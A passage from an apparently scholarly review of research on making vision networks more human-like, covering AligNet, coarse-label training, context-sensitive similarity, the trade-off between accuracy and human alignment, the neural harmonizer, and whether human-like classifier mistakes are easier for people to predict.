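| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 43.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

AligNet brought all four networks to about the same level. For SigLIP, adjusting the finished representation achieved nearly the whole gain, so that representation already contained most of the information about human similarity, but with the wrong weighting. ViT-L needed deeper changes. ViT-B, another network trained on labels, originally placed lizards close to plants and fruit of similar colour and texture, but after AligNet training it placed them close to other animals.

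### The Levels test

Most triplets in THINGS contain three unrelated objects, so they say little about finer distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people looking at ImageNet photographs. Some triplets showed three different kinds of thing, some showed three examples of one kind, and some showed two of one kind and one of another. Five people judged each triplet. The table gives the range of scores for seven student networks:

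| Triplet | Original networks | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three of one kind | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

The largest improvement was on triplets showing three different kinds of thing, where the right answer depends on broad relationships, such as whether two of the things are both alive. On triplets showing a single kind, most networks improved, but DINOv1, which had started out best, performed the same as before.

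Two of the scores after AligNet are higher than the agreement between people. As with error consistency, this can happen because individuals have quirks that a network may not share. Researchers compared each person with the majority of the other four, and each network with the majority of all five.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Google's chat system Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 61%, 61% and 90% on the three kinds of triplet. They say it scored well below their own networks, which is true for the first kind. But on two of the three kinds, its score is close to the rate at which people agree with each other. The model dates from 2025, so the result doesn't show what current chat systems can do.

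The AligNet networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities, and used response time as a sign of people's uncertainty. For triplets of three different kinds, the correlation between network uncertainty and response time rose from less than 0.2 to nearly 0.5, although the training data contained no response times.

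### Effects on other tasks

A representation organised by human similarity judgements might make new categories easier to learn, since a network that places lizards near other animals can learn the category "animal" better from a single lizard. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by freezing each network and training only a new last layer, with one labelled photograph per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and task, and DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of cat and dog rose to 2.7 times its original level.

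AligNet also helped when the test images differed from the training images. In the BREEDS tests, a classifier might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. Every network improved on all four tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong but people find easier, the gain was as much as 9.5 percentage points.

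AligNet also made some results worse, although most of the losses were small. SigLIP did slightly worse on ImageNet-C's corrupted photographs and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and sculptures. SigLIP2, its stronger successor, changed little or did worse on unusual images. DINOv1 became worse at matching people's judgements of small distorted patches, a kind of similarity that has little to do with what an object is. AligNet seems to help when a classifier's categories are poorly organised, and to help less when the problem is a damaged image or the network was already strong.

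Human judgements account for only part of the gains. The version of AligNet without human data provided most of the improvement in learning from one example, which shows that copying a strong teacher is useful in itself. Adding the human data helped in 80 of 110 further comparisons, usually by a small amount. The human data may matter more for BREEDS, where even the teacher improved after training on its own adjusted judgements, a gain that a stronger teacher cannot explain.

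Other studies also found that the benefit depends on the task. In 2023 Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship between similarity to people and the ability to learn from few examples. The models most and least like people did well, and those in between did worst. Resembling people is therefore not the only way for a model to learn efficiently.

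The same year, Stephanie Fu and colleagues released DreamSim, a measure of similarity trained on people's judgements of which of two generated images looked more like a third. These judgements reflect layout, pose and colour as well as the kind of object. A later study found that training networks on these judgements made them better at counting objects, estimating depth and finding matching images, but did not generally improve their classification of ordinary photographs and made some networks worse at it. People evidently judge similarity in more than one way, and a network that learns one of them may lose information that another task needs.

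### Training on a few coarse classes

AligNet's largest gains were in broad distinctions, so a network might be able to learn these without human similarity judgements. In May 2026, Mehta and Bonner tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by replacing ImageNet's 1,000 classes with between 2 and 64.

To make the new classes, Mehta and Bonner took an existing network's representations of all the ImageNet photographs and found the direction in which these varied most, the first principal component. They split the photographs at the median along this direction, which gave two classes. A second split along the next component gave four classes, a third gave eight, and so on. With CLIP as the existing network, the first component roughly separated natural things from manufactured ones. They then trained new networks from random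 weights to predict each photograph's class, without access to CLIP itself.

They measured how different each network's representations of every pair of THINGS objects were, ranked the pairs by difference, and correlated this ranking with one derived from people's choices. A small AlexNet-style network trained on only eight of the CLIP-derived classes correlated with people more strongly than any other existing network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. For 82% of the objects, its similarities were closer to people's than those of the same network trained on all 1,000 classes. Training on coarse classes with only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the total, still gave a better match than training on 1,000 classes with the full collection. Coarse training also worked for more modern convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

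The classes have to be meaningful. Classes derived from raw pixels, which vary mostly in brightness and colour, gave a poor match to people. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its classes carry some human knowledge into the new network, even though each label holds only three yes-or-no answers. But this knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because eight handmade classes also gave a better match than the 1,000 original classes, though not as good as CLIP's eight. The handmade classes were based on whether an object is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors.

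The result is striking, but the comparison favours coarse training. In a collection as varied as THINGS, most pairs of objects come from different broad groups, so a network that separates animals, food and vehicles cleanly will get most of the ranking roughly right, however it arranges the objects within each group. Mehta and Bonner did not include AligNet, the most relevant rival, or test whether the differences from the existing networks were statistically significant.

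They also did not test what the network can no longer tell apart. The training penalty is no lower if the network distinguishes a wolf from a dog, or even from a lion, when both fall into the same class. The network may still preserve some of these differences by accident, since a network can represent more than its task requires. But in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on coarse labels often neglect finer patterns. In their example, a network that learns only the label "dog" can separate dogs from other animals but does not usefully separate a husky from a poodle.

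*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) supports this with an experiment and a proof. Networks pretrained on the finest labels of a larger version of ImageNet did better on the usual 1,000 classes than networks pretrained on coarser labels. The proof, which assumes that categories form a suitable hierarchy, shows that a network trained on coarse labels learns the common or easy features well, while one trained on fine labels also learns rarer ones. The rarer features matter for difficult images in which the common ones are faint or missing, such as a photo of a dog whose head is out of view.

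However, finer labels do not always improve accuracy. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), networks sorted images into two broad classes, each made up of four narrower ones. Training on the eight narrow classes gave higher accuracy only when the dataset was small. With more data, training on the two broad classes was better, especially for networks with fewer weights. A plausible reason is that training on narrow classes makes a small network use some of its limited capacity for distinctions the task doesn't need.

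A coarse-trained network may therefore match people's overall sense of similarity and still be a poor classifier. People know that a wolf resembles a dog, but also that it isn't one. The Levels triplets with three examples of one kind would be a good test of whether coarse training preserves any knowledge of such distinctions. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that human vision also needs finer learning, and suggest starting with coarse classes and adding finer ones later.

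### Similarity that depends on context

All the methods so far give each image one fixed representation, so the similarity of two images never changes. People's judgements of similarity, however, depend on what else is in view. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart could go with the canoe because both are vehicles, or with the dog because its picture includes a horse. When a picture of a deer was shown as context, people grouped the cart with the dog.

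In April 2026 Born and colleagues introduced a method that adjusts similarity to the context. From the network's representation of the context image $c$, a small added layer computes a table of weights, $A_c$. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is then

$$s_{ij \mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are linearly adjusted representations of the two images, scaled to the same length. When the context is a deer, $A_c$ can give more weight to the parts of the representation that indicate animals and less to those that indicate vehicles. The rest works as in the ordinary odd-one-out test.

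The method improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version with the same linear adjustment but no context. It helped all three networks that Born and colleagues tried. It also helped the AligNet versions of those networks, so AligNet had not captured everything systematic in people's judgements.

The size of the gain depends partly on how the researchers constructed the test. The people who supplied the data saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it, rather than choosing an odd one out. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six triplets, each made up of the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones, with the central image as context. A model without the central image lacks part of the question people were answering, so supplying that image should help. A tougher comparison would be with a simple rule that rejects whichever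 image is least like the central one.

The method also cannot represent the asymmetry that Tversky found in people's similarity judgements, because the added layer constructs $A_c$ in a way that leaves the similarity of two images unchanged when they are swapped. An odd-one-out choice contains no information about the direction of comparison, so teaching a network this asymmetry would require a different kind of data.

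## Whether resembling people costs accuracy

Researchers often write about a trade-off between accuracy and human alignment, but they can mean three different things. The first is a trend across existing networks, in which the more accurate ones resemble people less. The second is an effect of intervention, in which making a given network more human-like also lowers its accuracy. The third is a conflict built into some alignment scores, because a classifier that makes no mistakes cannot share people's mistakes. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. For example, accurate networks could resemble people less because of the data they were trained on, in which case making them more human-like might not reduce their accuracy.

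The trend exists for some measures of resemblance and reverses for others, and only some interventions reduce accuracy. The scores certainly conflict, but too weakly to explain how much current models differ from people.

### Which parts of a photograph matter

The best-known evidence for a downward trend comes from an online game called ClickMe. A player sees a photograph and marks the parts that identify the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and the player's partner, the network VGG-16, tries to name the object as quickly as possible. Combining many players' clicks gives a feature importance map, which records how likely people were to mark each pixel. The game has produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. People mostly marked the faces of animals and the useful parts of other objects, such as the spade of a shovel.

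Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with maps from 84 networks. To get a map from a network, they calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change its output. They then ranked the pixels by importance in both maps and correlated the two rankings. When they split the players into random halves, the maps from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.66. They divided the networks' correlations by this figure, so a score of 100% means a network matches people as well as people match each other.

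DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the best score, at only 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest top-1 accuracy of the 84, at 85.8%, but its maps matched people's at just 22%. BagNet-33, which processes small patches separately and has a top-1 accuracy of 63%, matched people equally well. Using the average of all the ClickMe maps for every photograph matched people better than half of the networks did, although this average mainly reflects people's tendency to mark the middle of a picture.

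Fel and colleagues found the same trend in two further tests. One used 200 maps from an earlier version of the game in which both players were people. The other tested both where the important parts are and how observers use them. The researchers showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture contained an animal. They then compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more pixels were visible. The closest match to people was again a network with low accuracy, BagNet-33.

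In 2025 Linsley and colleagues repeated the ClickMe comparison with smoothed maps and a newer, larger set of networks. The match between the networks' maps and people's again rose with accuracy and then fell steeply, but this time it peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps explained about half of the variance in people's. The height and position of the peak therefore seem to depend on the choice of networks and on smoothing, while the fall does not.

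A network's map is also an imperfect record of how it works. Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that maps of this kind were enough to reveal biases in simple cases but did little to help people understand networks in complex ones. The test favours networks that ignore the background, because ClickMe players mark what identifies the object. A network that uses the lawn behind a dog scores lower even when the lawn helps identify the dog.

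Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. Accurate networks may use helpful evidence that people miss, or they may rely on quirks of ImageNet. Linsley and colleagues show examples in which a vision transformer relied on watermarks and backgrounds. The relabelling of ImageNet also supports the second explanation, since one of the most accurate classifiers, EVA-02, often gave labels that trained annotators had rejected.

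### Similarity and distortion

When researchers use people's judgements of similarity instead, the downward trend disappears. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, ran a wide range of networks on the odd-one-out task and found a correlation of only 0.099 between top-1 accuracy and agreement with people, so accuracy accounts for about 1% of the variation in agreement. More accurate networks did much better when the right answers came from predefined categories instead of people, so the form of the task does not explain the weak correlation.

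The same study compared networks that differed in only one respect. ResNet-50s trained with different objectives varied substantially in how often they agreed with people. Different architectures trained with the same objective agreed with people about equally often, although their accuracies on ImageNet were far apart. The number of weights made no difference. Networks trained on captioned images or very large collections were the closest to people, but more data of this kind may not bring them much closer. After a linear adjustment, they all scored between 60% and 61.5%, against a human ceiling of 67%, whether they had been trained on 400 million images or 6.6 billion.

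Agreement with people about image distortion also tends to fall as accuracy rises. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that vision transformers matched people less well when they were larger, trained for longer, regularised more strongly (to discourage overfitting) or trained on images with heavier random alterations. All four changes usually raise accuracy. Random alterations may reduce the match because they teach a network to give the same label however an image has been altered, whereas people can name the object in a damaged photograph and still notice the damage.

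### Two opposite trends for shape bias

Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, measured shape bias in 624 networks trained on ImageNet. More accurate networks tended to have a higher shape bias, with a correlation of 0.45. The most accurate network, a version of Noisy Student, also had the highest shape bias, at just over 60%. The researchers suggest that special training to encourage the use of shape may be unnecessary if this trend continues. The correlation was 0.78 in one family of convolutional networks, but it was only 0.22 and not statistically significant in a family of vision transformers.

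In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, however, Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy on ordinary photographs like those in ImageNet fell as shape bias rose, with no major exceptions. They compared 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and differed only in how they were trained.

Both studies use the same measure, so their correlations must differ because of the choice of networks. Oliveira and colleagues' networks varied in architecture and size, and some had extra training data. Noisy Student learned from 300 million additional images, which may have raised both its accuracy and its shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper's collection included many networks trained on adversarial images and some trained on stylised ones. Both kinds of training raise shape bias and reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Neither correlation therefore shows how changing shape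 bias alone would affect accuracy.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the popular idea that human-like biases help a network with unfamiliar images. They measured accuracy separately on damaged photographs, on drawings and other renditions of objects, and under adversarial attack:

- Among networks without adversarial training, those with a higher shape bias were moderately better at recognising drawings, sketches and stylised images, but no better with damaged photographs.
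- Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on these renditions and under attack was highest at a shape bias of about 50%, and lower on either side.
- A preference for coarse detail had no consistent relationship with accuracy across all the networks, except under attack, where it helped.

Although people find images reduced to fine detail almost unrecognisable, the networks that could make some use of fine detail alone tended to do better on everything except adversarial images. Even the best network recognised only 9% of pictures this way, and beyond a certain point, improving at this brought no further gain. The researchers warn that the result could reflect quirks shared by the test collections. No single bias predicted how well a network would generalise overall.

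### Fit to the visual cortex

Neuroscientists measure resemblance inside the brain. They show pictures to a monkey and record from cells in its inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. They then run a network on the same pictures. If $z$ is the list of responses in one of its layers, they look for the table of weights $W$ and the constants $b$ that make

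$$\hat{y} = Wz + b$$

as close as possible to the cells' responses, $y$. The network's fit is the correlation between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ on pictures that played no part in choosing the weights, usually divided by the highest correlation that such noisy recordings allow.

About a year after AlexNet appeared, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to name objects predicted these cells better than one trained on recordings from them. Later work found that networks that classified images more accurately also tended to predict the cells better. Many vision scientists hoped that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better classifiers.

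More accurate networks no longer seem to be better at predicting how cells in the monkey visual cortex respond to images. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, tested 135 networks and found that the more accurate ones predicted the cells' responses less well. Because the monkeys looked at different points in each photograph, the recordings also showed which parts the cells responded to. The cells responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, whereas the units that best matched them in the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background. In the 2025 follow-up, predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the variance in the cells' responses, and then worsened as accuracy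 increased further.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and found that fit to the cortex levelled off at a score of about 0.48 rather than declining. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (November 2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended this to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, including brain scans, and fit levelled off on all of them. Recent large models such as DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar levels of fit, despite large differences in size and training data.

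Both groups' methods could have influenced their conclusions. The 2023 recordings covered only 28 photographs and 95 cells, all in areas that the researchers had chosen because they respond to faces. The decline also appears in other recordings, but Linsley and colleagues' argument relies on the best networks at each level of accuracy, and these differ in many ways besides accuracy. Some of their examples fit a plateau equally well. EVA-02, from 2023, predicted the cells about as well as a small network from 2019. On the other side, Gokce and colleagues summarised their results with the curve

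$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the fit and $X$ is the amount of computation, data or weights. With positive $A$ and $\alpha$, this curve can flatten out as it approaches $E$, but it can never turn downward. The individual results do look like a plateau, but the curve could hide a mild decline. It is safe to conclude that higher accuracy no longer improves the fit, and less certain that it makes the fit worse.

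Even in Gokce and Schrimpf's experiment, resemblance in behaviour kept improving. They measured how well each network's confusions between objects matched those of primates, and this match rose closely with accuracy. Their fitted curve puts the remaining mismatch at

$$1 - S = 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

where $C$ is the training computation in units of $10^{13}$ operations. The curve approaches a perfect match, but extremely slowly. Halving the mismatch would take $2^{1/0.06}$, or about 100,000, times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf also caution that the curve may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

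### Why the trends differ

The table compares the trends in these studies as accuracy on ImageNet rises:

| Measure of resemblance | Networks | Trend | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to ClickMe maps | 84 | Falls beyond DenseNet121 | Fel and colleagues |
| Judgements of distortion | Vision transformers | Falls | *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* |
| Odd-one-out choices | Many kinds | Almost none | Muttenthaler and colleagues |
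| Shape bias | 624 of many kinds | Rises | Oliveira and colleagues |
| Shape bias | 48 ResNet-50s | Falls | Gavrikov and Keuper |
| Confusions between objects | Over 600 | Rises | Gokce and Schrimpf |
| Fit to the visual cortex | 135 | Falls | Linsley and colleagues |
| Fit to the visual cortex | Over 600 | Levels off | Gokce and colleagues |

A likely explanation is that the measures test different things, and training for accuracy improves only some of them. A poor classifier confuses objects that no person would confuse, so the first improvements in accuracy make its confusions more human-like. Labels contain no information about which categories are alike, so learning them better need not change agreement on the odd-one-out task. A network scores well on ClickMe by attending to the object itself. Once it recognises most objects, it may gain its last few points of accuracy from context,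 fine differences between breeds and the habits of the people who labelled the photographs, none of which a ClickMe player would mark.

Whether accurate models are becoming less human-like depends on the measure and the set of models compared. Any such trend also reflects only the networks built by engineers who were trying to raise accuracy and had no reason to preserve resemblance to people, so it cannot show that accuracy and resemblance are incompatible.

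### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues tested this directly by training networks to be accurate and to use the same parts of a photograph as people do. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the usual training penalty:

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\rVert_2 + L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The new term is the first one. It compares $g$, the network's importance map for a photograph, with $\phi$, the ClickMe map for the same photograph, in several steps:

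- $P_i$ makes a series of smaller and blurrier copies of each map, and the penalty adds up the differences at every size. A network whose map covers the right area gets some credit even if the fine details are wrong.
- $z$ rescales each copy so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The two maps are in different units, and this makes only their patterns matter. For example, four pixels with importances of 0, 0, 2 and 6 become −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6, and so do four pixels with importances of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3.
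- The plus sign replaces negative values with zero, which leaves 0, 0, 0 and 1.6 in the example. The comparison then concerns only the areas that are more important than average to people or to the network.

The second term, $L_{\text{class}}$, is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct label too low a probability. The third sums the squares of all the network's weights, $\theta_j$, a standard way to limit overfitting. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the first and third terms count. Only about 15% of ImageNet's photographs have a ClickMe map, so the researchers left out the first term for the rest.

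They trained four networks this way. The vision transformer's match to people's maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, nearly twice the best score of any ordinary network, and its top-1 accuracy improved by about 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 made similar gains. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy improved very little, but its match to people rose a lot.

The harmonized networks were trained on ClickMe maps, so their better match on ClickMe is unsurprising, even though the researchers tested them on different photographs. The other results are more persuasive. Harmonized networks also matched the maps from the earlier game better. When more of the important pixels became visible, their accuracy rose in a way more like people's, although they had not been trained for this. In the 2023 study of the visual cortex, six harmonized networks predicted the cells' responses significantly better than the best ordinary network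 in all three sets of recordings.

The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in resemblance. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG-16 and ResNet-50 reached their usual published accuracy when trained without the harmonizer, so the harmonizer probably caused the improvement in those two. They mention no such check for the vision transformer, so part of its 4% gain could come from a better training procedure. How much of the benefit depends on human knowledge is also unclear. Maps that only outlined the object might teach a network to ignore the background just as well, and testing them would settle the question.

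The experiment refutes the strong claim that an accurate network must use different parts of the image from those people use, at least for networks of this size. None of the harmonized networks exceeded ConvNeXt's 85.8% accuracy, which is well below the 91% of today's best classifiers. Fel and colleagues did not try the method on CLIP because of the cost of training it, and they note that a model of that size might need more human maps.

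### What other methods cost

Other methods of making a network more human-like have had mixed effects on accuracy. The table separates familiar images, which resemble those used in training, from altered or unusual ones. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points unless the table gives another unit, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Method | Change in resemblance | Familiar images | Altered or unusual images | Reported by |
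|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural harmonizer, vision transformer | Match to ClickMe maps, 29% to 73% | about +4% | – | Fel and colleagues |
| Developmental diet, DVD-P | Shape bias, 34% to 70% | +2.0 | – | Lu and colleagues |
| Soft labels | Closer to people's spread of answers | +1.0 | +2.0 on loosely related objects | Peterson and colleagues |
| Stylised and ordinary images | Shape bias, 22% to at most 35% | −1.5 | Error score on damaged photographs, 76.7 to 69.3 | Geirhos and colleagues |
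| Developmental diet, DVD-B | Shape bias, 34% to 83% | −4.3 | About twice as accurate on strong noise, blur and bad weather | Lu and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | Metamers easier for people to recognise | −8.5 | Much more accurate under attack | Bunzel; Feather and colleagues |
| Stylised images only | Shape bias, 22% to 81% | −15.9 | Better on most distortions, worse on blur | Geirhos and colleagues |
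| AligNet, vision transformer ViT-L | Odd-one-out agreement, 35% to 61% | – | Up to +9.5 on misleading natural photographs, across all networks tested | Muttenthaler and colleagues |
| Blurring the input, OpenCLIP | Error consistency, 0.28 to 0.37 | – | −6 | Wolff and colleagues |

These figures come from different networks and test images, so the exact order means little, and some of the small gains could be chance. On familiar images, though, the larger losses come from methods that withhold useful evidence for much or all of training, or that force the network to ignore it. For example, a network trained only on stylised images cannot learn that fur helps to identify a cat. The harmonizer and soft labels add human information to the ordinary labels, and neither reduced accuracy. DVD-P is in between, since its network trains on almost normal photographs for three quarters of the time. DVD-B,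 which lost accuracy, takes twice as long to reach almost normal photographs.

Most of the methods improve accuracy on altered images, including some that reduce it on familiar ones. This makes sense if the damage destroys the evidence that the network has learned to do without. An engineer who expects noisy or unusual pictures might therefore accept lower accuracy on ImageNet. Blurring the input is the one method that doesn't help on altered images, because it happens at test time and removes detail from pictures that are already damaged.

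Training on human similarity judgements can also make a network more brain-like. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet networks with their original versions and found that the average correlation with activity in the inferotemporal cortex rose from 0.352 to 0.404.

Gokce and colleagues got a similar result by training on brain recordings. Like the harmonizer, their method added a second term to the ordinary ImageNet penalty, this one for failing to predict the recordings. Fit improved steadily as they added more recordings, and the gains carried over to other sets of recordings, except for one noisy set that made the fit slightly worse. The plateau therefore seems to be a limit of training on labels and images alone, not of the networks.

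### Conflicts built into the scores

In its remaining sense, the trade-off is arithmetic, because a classifier that is much more accurate than people can have only limited error consistency with them. This limit applies only to measures that compare right and wrong answers on the same images. A classifier could label every ImageNet photograph correctly and still have a shape bias of 96%, because the two scores come from different pictures. The same is true of odd-one-out choices. A ClickMe score depends on which pixels matter to a network, so its definition doesn't prevent a perfect classifier from matching people. Some of the low error consistency of very accurate networks is therefore unavoidable, but the falling ClickMe scores of accurate networks result from the networks themselves, not from how the score is defined.

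For current models, however, the unavoidable part is small. In Athreya and Malladi's 2026 test on silhouettes, people were right 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 83%. Those accuracies allow an error consistency of up to 0.69, but the model scored 0.32. Wolff and colleagues likewise found that existing models could improve in both accuracy and error consistency on the benchmark, because they are far below the best possible combinations of the two.

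Wolff and colleagues nevertheless believe that the conflict is more than arithmetical. They argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy "is bound to use features that humans do not use", which should generally make its behaviour less human. This may often be true in practice, but it does not follow from high accuracy alone. People in these experiments make careless mistakes and see each picture for only a fifth of a second, so a machine could outperform them by using the same evidence more reliably. People can also become more accurate through practice, as the trained ImageNet annotators did, and presumably still see the photographs as a person does.

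## Whether human-like mistakes are easier to predict

Users who can foresee a classifier's mistakes know when to check its answers, and some researchers expect human-like mistakes to be easier to foresee. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) asserts that users "are more forgiving when errors are predictable or resemble human reasoning", and proposes a second model to catch the mistakes that a person would rarely make. People rate a machine with human-like mistakes as more predictable, but whether they actually predict it better is much less certain, because the experiments that measured prediction used ordinary classifiers.

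### From resemblance to predictability

The argument has three steps:

1. People predict a machine by imagining what they would do themselves.
2. This works where the machine's mistakes resemble their own.
3. A machine with human-like mistakes is therefore more predictable.

If people really do predict this way, the rest is partly arithmetic. On a test with two possible answers, a person who expects a classifier to give the person's own answer will be right whenever both are right or both are wrong. That share of images is the observed agreement, and rearranging the formula for error consistency gives

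$$c_{\text{obs}} = c_{\text{exp}} + \kappa\,(1 - c_{\text{exp}})$$

In the earlier example, a person was right on 80% of the images and a model on 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the person's predictions would be right 74% of the time. This would rise to 90% if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. With more than two possible labels, the predictions could be worse, because the person and the model might choose different wrong ones.

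Existing methods offer much smaller gains. Blurring OpenCLIP's input made its mistakes more like people's but also made it less accurate, so observed agreement rose only from about 73% to 75% when the whole benchmark is treated as a single test. Agreement differs more between some pairs of models. On Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes, agreement with people works out at about 85% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% for Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 is more accurate.

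The argument also does not cover pictures that people find easy. Someone who labels every picture correctly shares no mistakes with a classifier, so imagining their own answer cannot warn them of its errors. Resemblance can help on these pictures only if people sense which ones they might have got wrong and expect the classifier to fail on those.

### Decision aids with artificial mistakes

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) is the most direct test. It compared decision aids that were equally accurate but made mistakes on different cases. It used three yes-or-no tasks: judging from a photograph whether someone is over 21, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and predicting whether someone on a speed date wants to see the other person again. Only the first task uses images.

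To find out which cases people find hard, the researchers first asked 305 people, about 100 per task, to judge 50 cases each. They then made the aids by changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones, without training a classifier. A human-like aid was wrong only on the cases that people most often got wrong, and an anti-human-like aid only on those that people most often got right. A third kind was wrong on random cases. Each kind came in two versions, one as accurate as a majority vote of the people (60% to 76%, depending on the task) and one that was 84% accurate. Across the three tasks, this made 18 aids.

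In the main study, 596 participants each used one aid. For every case they gave an answer, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. During the first 25 cases they learned the correct answer each time, which gave them a chance to work out the aid's habits. During the other 25 they received no feedback but won or lost ten cents per answer. After each half they rated how useful the aid was and how well they could predict its answers, both on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. The table gives averages over all the tasks, some of them calculated from the published regression results:

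| | Human-like mistakes | Random mistakes | Anti-human-like mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid agreed with the participant's first answer | 74% | 56% | 43% |
| Rated predictability | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Rated usefulness | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Participants' estimate of its accuracy | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| Opposing advice that participants took | 43% | 31% | 26% |

Participants rated the human-like aids about 0.6 points more predictable than the anti-human-like ones. They were also much more willing to change their answer when a human-like aid disagreed with them, whether its advice was good or bad. The aids were right about 75% of the time on average, which participants estimated almost correctly for the human-like aids and underestimated for the anti-human-like ones.

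The first row shows how well participants could have predicted each aid by expecting it to agree with them. For the anti-human-like aids, this would have been less accurate than chance, and participants would have done better to expect the opposite of their own answer. That rule is as simple as the one for the human-like aids, yet participants rated the anti-human-like aids less predictable than aids with random mistakes. Evidently 25 cases with feedback did not make the rule obvious. This fits the idea that people start from their own answer and find it hard to move away from it.

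But participants only rated how predictable an aid felt. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not ask them to predict its answers, and suggest this for future research. They also acknowledge that their artificial aids are more extreme than real ones. The mistakes of most real classifiers overlap with people's more than chance would produce, but far less than a human-like aid's do. Making a real classifier's mistakes more human-like would therefore probably raise its rating by less than the 0.34 points between aids with random and human-like mistakes. Participants also rated the 84% accurate versions about 0.22 points more predictable than the less accurate ones.

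### Predicting real classifiers

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, measured how well people predict a classifier's answers. They showed people ImageNet photographs with two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and asked which one a ResNet-50 had chosen. The network had misclassified two thirds of the photographs, and people received no feedback on their predictions. A person who knew every correct label and expected the network to agree would have predicted all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes. The 76 people who received no help came fairly close to this pattern, predicting 85% of the correct answers but only 33% of the mistakes. Random guessing would have given 50% for both.

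Yang and colleagues conclude that people project their own beliefs onto the classifier. That is plausible, but people who trusted the classifier to be right would produce the same pattern. The gap was wider for familiar categories, which we would expect under either explanation, since people are more likely to know the right label for those.

Another 66 people also saw four helpful examples from the training photographs, along with maps of the pixels that mattered to the network. They predicted more of the mistakes (44%) but fewer of the correct answers (79%). Their predictions were more accurate overall (55% against 50%), but only because the test contained so many mistakes. At ResNet-50's usual accuracy of 76%, the same rates would make about 71% of predictions right with the explanations and 73% without. The explanations seem to have made people generally more suspicious of the network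 as well as better at spotting its errors.

However, people do not always expect a classifier to agree with them. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label pictures as being about baseball. Most of the other pictures showed different sports. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in each block of 20, and the participants could tell baseball from other sports about 98% of the time. If they had always predicted that the classifier would give their own answer, they would have scored about 14, but they averaged only 12 in the first block. They must therefore have expected mistakes, but in the wrong places. On average, they predicted two more errors per block that did not happen than errors that did.

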